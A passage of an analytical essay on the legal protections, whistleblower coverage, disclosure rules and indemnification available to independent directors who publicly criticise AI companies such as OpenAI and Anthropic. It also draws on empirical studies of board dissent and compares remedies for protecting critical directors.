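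Kalisman sued and asked for the legal advice the board had received. Laster, the judge, largely agreed. He wrote that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and that a company cannot choose which directors get which information. He listed three situations in which a board may keep legal advice from a director:

- The director agreed to the limit in advance.
- The board openly set up a committee without the director, and the committee took its own legal advice.
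- The director and the company had become such clear opponents that the director could no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for them too.

The other directors also argued that Kalisman might use the information to harm the company. Laster replied that fear of misuse was not enough, since the company could sue him if he misused it. Concrete evidence that he planned to misuse it might have changed the result.

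Under these rules, a critical paper based on public facts gives a board little reason to withhold information from the director who wrote it. The paper shows that she disagrees with the company, but not that she leaks secrets or is about to sue. If she had published confidential test results, her colleagues would have the kind of evidence that Laster found missing.

A company's managers, including its chief executive, cannot decide by themselves to deny a director the company's privileged information. Bouchard, then the head of the Court of Chancery, held this in a 2020 ruling in litigation over the office company WeWork.

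But a board majority can still keep sensitive work from a critic by moving it to a committee she does not sit on. According to Akin Gump, the Market Basket decision lets directors form a committee without a colleague if they have a rational basis for it, such as a belief that the colleague may pass confidential information to an opponent. A rational basis is easier to show than concrete evidence of misuse, so directors could use a committee even when they could not openly refuse to give the critic the board's papers.

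Directors can also inspect the company's records under section 220(d) of the *General Corporation Law* if their purpose is reasonably related to their position. The company has to prove that a purpose is improper. Checking whether a model is safe to release is clearly part of a director's job, but gathering material for a journal article probably is not. A director who wants records for both purposes should be careful about which one she states.

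These rights are most useful to people who can afford to enforce them. Kalisman got his ruling on 17 April 2013, 16 days after he sued, with several lawyers and the largest shareholder on his side. A university researcher may have neither. The rights also belong only to directors. Kolter and Christiano are observers on OpenAI's commercial board, so they have only the access there that OpenAI's agreements and policies give them.

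### Whistleblower laws that leave directors out

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, most of these laws are meant for employees, who can lose their wages, so the laws usually don't cover an independent director.

California's SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company.

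SB 53 requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. Developers must withhold a report from any officer or director who is accused in it. If an employee reports that a model is dangerous, the law protects the employee, but not a director who learns of the danger from that report and passes it on.

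| Rule | Whom it protects | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Not covered |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of listed companies and their contractors who report suspected fraud | Not covered for board work |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report securities violations to the regulator and suffer for it in their employment | Usually not covered, since a board seat is not ordinarily employment |
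| Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17 | Any individual who contacts the commission about a possible securities violation | Covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025 | Employees and independent contractors | Not named |
| EU Directive 2019/1937 | People who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work | Named, including non-executive members |

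The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. Under its Rule 21F-17, a company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop a director from telling the SEC that the company may have misled investors about safety. The rule protects communication with the SEC, not statements in a paper or an interview.

The 2025 bill would protect people who report AI dangers as well as violations of federal law. A director might claim protection as an independent contractor, since American tax law generally treats directors' fees as self-employment income. The argument is uncertain because tax status does not settle who counts as a contractor under another law. Congress could easily remove the doubt by adding board members to the bill's definition of who is covered.

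Article 4 of the EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) covers members of a company's "administrative, management or supervisory body", including non-executive ones. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the directive to people who report violations of that act. If a company harms someone who made a protected report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason.

An American director might still struggle to use the directive. EU countries apply it through their own laws and courts, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main board is in Europe. Both companies offer their models there and must comply with the AI Act, so a director could have a relevant violation to report. But no court is known to have decided whether a European law would protect her seat on a Delaware board.

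### A report is different from a published opinion

Even a director whom whistleblower law covers does not gain a general right to publish. The EU directive mainly protects people who report a breach inside the organisation or to a public authority. It protects someone who goes public in more limited circumstances:

- They had already reported to an authority, directly or after reporting internally, and it did not take appropriate action in time.
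- They had good reason to think that the breach could be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They had good reason to think that an authority would not deal with the breach properly, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation.

Toner's paper would not have qualified for protection, because she and her co-authors assessed how well OpenAI had signalled its intentions and did not reveal a breach of the law. Christiano's warning would probably not qualify either, because he predicted a danger from the whole industry's methods and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular rule.

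SB 53 would suit Christiano's subject slightly better, because an employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger has to be specific and substantial, and the employee has to report it to one of the permitted recipients, so a general essay addressed to the public would not count.

A director who uses only public facts has the strongest defence against a claim of disloyalty, but whistleblower law gives her almost no protection because she has revealed nothing new. If she has secret evidence of a violation, publishing it carries a much greater legal risk, though she may have strong protection in Europe if she reports it through the right channel.

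### What Anthropic must disclose when a director leaves

Anthropic's stock market listing has given its directors another way to put a disagreement on the public record. American listed companies must announce important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors who leave.

A company must make a fuller disclosure if a director resigns, or refuses to stand again, because of a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. The rule applies if an executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company must give the date, list the director's committee seats and briefly describe the dispute. It must also publish any letter the director wrote to it about the circumstances of the departure. The director gets a copy of the company's account and can send a reply, which the company must file within two business days of receiving it.

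Suppose an Anthropic director resigned because she thought the company had released a model before testing was complete. If she said so in her resignation letter, Anthropic would have to publish the letter, and managers could not soften her wording. She should still leave out secret test results, since the filing rule does not cancel her duty of confidentiality.

The rule is much weaker when someone else ends a director's term. If a director is removed for cause, the company has to explain the circumstances, but if she is removed without cause, it only has to report the fact and the date. Anthropic's trustees could remove a critic from one of their seats, and the filing might be a single sentence. The same notice is enough when a director resigns for personal reasons, and companies often add that the departure was not due to any disagreement.

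A critic who expects to lose her seat may therefore do better to resign first and explain why in writing. But she would give up her vote, and the trustees might not have been planning to remove her.

The OpenAI Foundation does not file these forms, because it is a nonprofit without shareholders. If Kolter or Christiano resigned from its board over a model release, Item 5.02 would not require the Foundation to publish their reasons. Item 5.02 also did not apply to OpenAI when Toner and McCauley left in 2023.

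### Who pays if someone sues

Delaware law lets companies protect their directors from much of the cost of a lawsuit, which makes a threat to sue less frightening. Nonprofits can generally do the same.

Under section 145 of the *General Corporation Law*, a company may **indemnify** a director, meaning it covers the costs of a claim made against her because she is a director. She must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. If an outsider sues her, the company can cover damages and settlements as well as legal fees. If the company sues her, it can normally cover only her legal expenses, and if she loses, she needs a court's approval even for those. A director who successfully defends herself is entitled to her legal expenses.

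Indemnification may come years later, so **advancement** is often more useful. The company pays the legal bills as they arrive, and the director promises to repay the money if a court decides she was not entitled to it. Delaware law allows advancement but doesn't require it, though many companies promise it in their bylaws or in a contract with each director. A company that has made this promise may have to pay for the defence of a director it is suing.

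The promise matters most if the company makes it before the paper is published. A company generally cannot take away a right to indemnification or advancement granted in its charter or bylaws after the conduct that led to the claim, unless the original provision allowed this. A researcher joining a board should therefore ask for a written right to advancement before she publishes anything.

These protections apply to claims that arise from her role as a director, so they may not cover every claim over a paper she writes as a professor. A suit by the company for disloyalty clearly arises from that role. But if a competitor sued her for defamation, the company could argue that the claim had nothing to do with its board, and she might then have to rely on her university.

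Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company cannot or will not, but policies often exclude claims that a company brings against its own directors. The exclusion exists mainly to stop companies and directors from staging lawsuits to collect insurance money. It can also leave a director who criticises her company without cover if the company sues her, although some policies make an exception for defence costs.

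A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such a provision would help against a claim that directors dismissed a chief executive without enough planning, which was one possible basis for the lawsuits investors considered in November 2023. The charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty, so it would not protect a director who leaked confidential tests.

In 2023, a lawyer told Toner that she would breach her duties by staying on the board. That warning also concerned loyalty, at least in part. It is not publicly known what advancement rights or insurance she had at the time.

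## What pressure on a critical director does to oversight

A director who publishes criticism of her own company risks legal bills, and she may also lose her seat, her access to information or her colleagues' trust. Each loss can weaken the board's oversight in a different way. There are too few AI cases to show how often this happens, and most of the evidence comes from studies of how directors at ordinary companies vote and how they leave.

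### Directors who censor themselves

Suppose a chief executive reprimands a director for a paper and then tries to remove her. Other directors hear about it and decide that they could lose their own seats if they criticize the company. They soften what they write, and perhaps what they say in meetings, so the board challenges the chief executive less often.

OpenAI's reprimand of Toner and the attempt to remove her are fairly well documented, but there is no evidence that they silenced another director. Kolter's silence about the 2026 incidents has several innocent explanations, and Christiano published his warning nearly three years after the dispute over Toner became public.

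Open dissent is rare even where directors have little to fear. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied a year of minutes from each of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. They found that boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. The government appointed these directors, and in practice their reappointment did not depend on how they or the company performed.

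In their 2011 working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that directors argued before they voted, but those who held the minority view often voted with the majority anyway, and only 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. A record with few dissenting votes is therefore poor evidence that someone has intimidated a board. Sometimes the pressure was visible, though. When one board wanted to cut the budget, the chief executive said he considered this close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his proposed budget.

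A better test compares directors on the same board who have different amounts to lose. China has required listed companies to disclose independent directors' votes since 2004. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers the 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. In those years, independent directors dissented at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and 5.9% of them dissented at least once.

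Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms, so only those in their first term have to worry about reappointment. Jiang and colleagues found that when a proposal split the independent directors, those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second. The gap remained after accounting for how long each director had served in the industry, so experience does not seem to explain it.

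The timing of dissent supports the same conclusion. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013), which also used Chinese data, found that 27% of dissent came in the 60 days before either the board chair or the dissenting director left, although those periods made up only 4% of the average director's tenure. The published version (2015) adds that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them was gone. Some of the departing directors may have been leaving because of the dispute, so the timing alone does not prove that they had been holding back. But together with the difference between first and second terms, it is good evidence that directors speak more freely when management has less influence over their future.

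Toner fits this pattern, since she criticised OpenAI much more strongly after she left the board. Christiano does not, because he published his warning on his first day.

Directors also learn from what happens to their peers. In *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a newer study of Chinese boards, Ding and co-authors found that independent directors voted against management more often after a regulator had penalised someone in their network for negligent oversight. Punishing a director for criticism might make others less likely to oppose management, but the study did not test that.

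### Executives who tell the critic less

An executive who expects a director to publish may leave things out of the director's briefings. The director then has fewer facts to use when questioning management, and if every director gets the same papers, the whole board knows less.

Most of Toner and McCauley's examples of what Altman failed to tell the board predate the paper. They suggest that a chief executive can keep a board uninformed, but they don't show that criticism makes this more likely. Nobody has publicly claimed that Toner's briefings got worse after October 2023.

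Managers have other reasons to hide bad news. At one of the Israeli companies, the figures on daily operations became so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board.

Persistent questions can make a difference. Two of the Israeli boards had to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One accepted a total cost without learning the assumptions behind it. The other asked which employees would qualify and what kind of people the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only after getting answers at its next meeting. On average, boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed, but the rate ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another.

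The minutes do not show whether directors received everything they asked for. Neither the Israeli nor the Chinese researchers measured whether managers tell a critic less than they tell other directors, so that part of the argument is still conjecture.

### Replacing critics with people who agree

A company that has had trouble with one critic may look for a more agreeable successor. If it does this several times, hardly anyone on the board will object to what executives do, so executives will seldom need to pressure directors.

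OpenAI's history only partly supports this. Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, but OpenAI later appointed Kolter and Christiano to it.

In China, companies reappointed 44.6% of directors who had dissented on their boards, compared with 55.6% of those directors' colleagues. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7% against 7.1%). Jiang and colleagues could not confirm that dissent caused these departures, but they found that dissenters left their *other* boards no more often than fellow directors there. This makes it less likely that dissenters were simply giving up board work.

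Researchers disagree about what dissent does to a director's wider career. According to Jiang and colleagues, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than colleagues who had not dissented, but only less prominent directors benefited. Ma and Khanna found that dissent made directors more likely to stop serving on boards altogether, a loss they estimated at more than 10% of annual income. *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?* reports no long-term reward for vigilant directors in China and suggests that companies may prefer lax ones.

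These results are partly compatible, since some dissenters may gain seats while others lose all of theirs. The studies also used different records. Jiang and colleagues counted votes, and they say Ma and Khanna used the formal opinions that independent directors issue about company decisions.

A university researcher has less to lose from either outcome than someone who lives on directors' fees. Toner lost her board seat and went on to lead CSET. The board may lose more than the critic does, particularly if it replaces her with an executive. Jiang and colleagues found that lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and people who chaired or ran other companies were the least likely. Two of OpenAI's newer directors, Vélez and Vince, run companies.

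Appointing professors to a board does not guarantee more dissent. Ma and Khanna did not find that academics dissented significantly more than other directors, so dissent may depend on the particular researcher and how secure their seat is.

### A removal that changes the majority

Removing a critical director can decide later votes on subjects unrelated to her paper. Removing Toner in October 2023 might have broken the even split on OpenAI's board, but this is conjecture because she stayed on the board until after it dismissed Altman.

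Few ordinary boards are so evenly balanced. About two-thirds of the disputed Chinese proposals drew dissent from only one independent director, and 92% of all disputed proposals passed. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent, so removing one critic would rarely have changed the outcome of a vote.

The danger is greatest on small or closely divided boards. OpenAI's Foundation now has 11 directors, so one removal is less likely to be decisive. Larger boards may also be more willing to disagree. In the Israeli companies, each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive by about 20%, according to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach. At Anthropic, one removal could still deprive the trust of its majority until it filled the seat.

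### What outsiders no longer learn

When a director criticises her company in public, investors, regulators and customers learn that someone with inside access is worried. If she stays silent or leaves without explanation, they may not find out until something goes wrong.

Toner's paper contained no new facts about OpenAI, so outsiders would have lost little information without it. They learned much more from her later interviews and the testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Some of that testimony concerned events in 2022 but became public only in 2026, so outsiders may have to wait years to learn about concerns that directors keep inside the boardroom.

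In ordinary companies, outsiders react when they learn of dissent. Jiang and colleagues found that after Chinese companies disclosed dissent, news coverage rose to more than four times its normal level and share prices fell by an average of 2.0% to 2.6%. Ma and Khanna estimated a smaller fall of 0.97%. Dissent also almost always led the securities regulator to investigate. So a director who lost the vote could still alert people with the power to act.

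Resignations can have a similar effect. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) compared 52 public resignations by outside directors of American companies between 1990 and 2003 with 52 quiet ones. In about half of the public resignations, the director criticised the company. In the rest, the director claimed to be too busy. In the six months after public criticism, companies changed managers more often and their shares outperformed the market. This evidence is encouraging but rests on roughly 26 cases, and companies in trouble often change managers anyway.

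Directors may also leave to protect themselves. *The dark side of outside directors* reports that after surprise departures, companies had worse results, corrected their accounts more often and faced more fraud lawsuits. The departures don't seem to have caused these problems. Gocek's research digest, *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), explains that directors leave because they expect them.

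Increasing directors' personal penalties for failure can therefore backfire. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* reports that when China increased the fines for directors who miss false accounts, more of them resigned, especially from companies where false accounts were more likely. Companies can lose their most careful directors just when they need them, and outsiders may not realise why. The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) advises resigning directors to leave in a "clear and amicable" way. That is sensible for the director, but a friendly announcement makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the director left in protest or simply retired.

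### How far the comparison goes

All of these studies concern votes and resignations, not research papers. A director who votes against a proposal is doing her job in a formal setting, and in China the law makes the vote public, whereas a director who writes a paper chooses its subject, timing and audience. Her colleagues may resent a paper more than a vote, and if so, the studies understate the risk. The studies could also overstate it, because a paper about last year's product launch does not block anyone's plans.

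The companies also differ. The state ultimately controlled 63% of Chinese listed companies in 2004 and about 42% in 2012, while the OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders. Khanna and Ma (2013) caution against extending their results beyond China and describe startups and nonprofits as especially important subjects for future research.

The researchers measured share prices, careers and regulatory penalties rather than safety, and these are weak evidence of whether a company tested a product properly. The studies give good reason to think that pressure can silence directors, but they cannot show how strong the effect would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

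### The harm that publishing can do

A director who publishes without warning can weaken the board as well. Colleagues who think she may write about them have reason to say less in front of her. They may settle matters in private calls instead, where nobody takes minutes and she cannot object.

Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016) note in *Dissenting Directors*, a study of Italian listed companies, that most legal systems keep board discussions private partly so that directors can talk openly about delicate issues. They also point out that a dissenter may be pursuing a personal agenda or seeking attention, and that dissent can polarise a board and reduce trust.

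The Israeli directors argued in private and then usually voted together, which shows how much directors can disagree behind closed doors. Publicity may keep some of that disagreement out of the formal record. Khanna and Ma expect Chinese boards to work harder at settling conflicts before a vote because they have to disclose dissent. Managers could do this by improving a bad proposal or by wearing down the person who objects to it.

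Toner lost some goodwill with Sutskever because of her paper. But no one has testified that he or anyone else became less open with her, and within weeks he joined her in voting to dismiss Altman.

Someone suing the company can also quote a director's published criticism to argue that the board knew of a danger. Executives may respond by putting less in writing, which makes oversight harder for every director. This concern has some basis, but in the best-documented legal use of Toner's paper so far, OpenAI's own lawyer asked Sutskever about it under oath.

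Customers who read a director's criticism may move to a rival that is no safer but whose directors publish nothing. The company would then lose business for having appointed an outspoken researcher, and other companies would have a reason not to appoint one. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Even a director with good motives can lose influence by objecting to everything. Perkins Coie suggests that directors who disagree with a company's strategy should keep asking whether they are still an effective voice on the board. For a safety researcher, the answer depends partly on whether her colleagues still bring her their concerns.

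### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice without a veto | Surprise and lost trust among colleagues | DeepMind Health's panel had it; no public rule for OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors | Gives executives time to lobby the author |
| Written publication policy | Self-censorship caused by unclear rules | No public example for directors at either company | A strict policy could forbid most criticism |
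| Recusal | Conflicts of interest, including over rivals | Christiano's government work; no public rule for directors' research | Costs the board a vote or the public a critic |
| Independent counsel | Silence or resignation after a legal threat | DeepMind Health's panel could hire lawyers; no public guarantee for individual directors at either company | Cannot reveal documents the director has never heard of |
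| Removal by an outside body | Executives lobbying fellow directors for votes | Anthropic's trust, for four seats | Executives can lobby the outside body |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissal over an accurate paper | Likely at Anthropic if the founders give up control and it staggers directors' terms | Also protects ineffective directors |
| Published reasons for a departure | Outsiders missing a warning | Required of Anthropic for some resignations, but not of the OpenAI Foundation | Says little when someone else removes the director |

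Advance notice and a written policy would be the easiest measures to introduce, because they don't change who holds power. The policy should explicitly allow directors to criticise the company using public information. Otherwise, executives could treat any unwelcome paper as a breach.

Neither measure would stop colleagues from voting a critic off the board. The Chinese evidence on first and second terms suggests that job security matters more, since directors dissented more when they no longer needed reappointment. A single long term would also remove the need for reappointment, whereas the yearly elections in OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made directors seek it every year.

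Recusal needs care because a director who agrees never to write about her own company gives executives the silence that pressure is meant to produce, without their having to threaten her. She could instead step aside from a board decision closely connected with her research.

Independent counsel would have been most useful to Toner in November 2023, when a company lawyer told her she had to resign. A director whose briefings leave things out would benefit less from counsel than from staff who work for the board and can question engineers directly.

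Requiring companies to publish reasons for directors' departures seems to make more disputes public. Dewally and Peck cite a sample of 168 resignations from 1995 to 2006, collected by the finance researchers Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen, in which resignations over disputes more than doubled after the American disclosure rule took effect in 2004. Directors may also have become quicker to resign in those years, so the rule may not explain the whole increase. The OpenAI Foundation could voluntarily adopt a similar rule, and could also extend it to directors removed by their colleagues.
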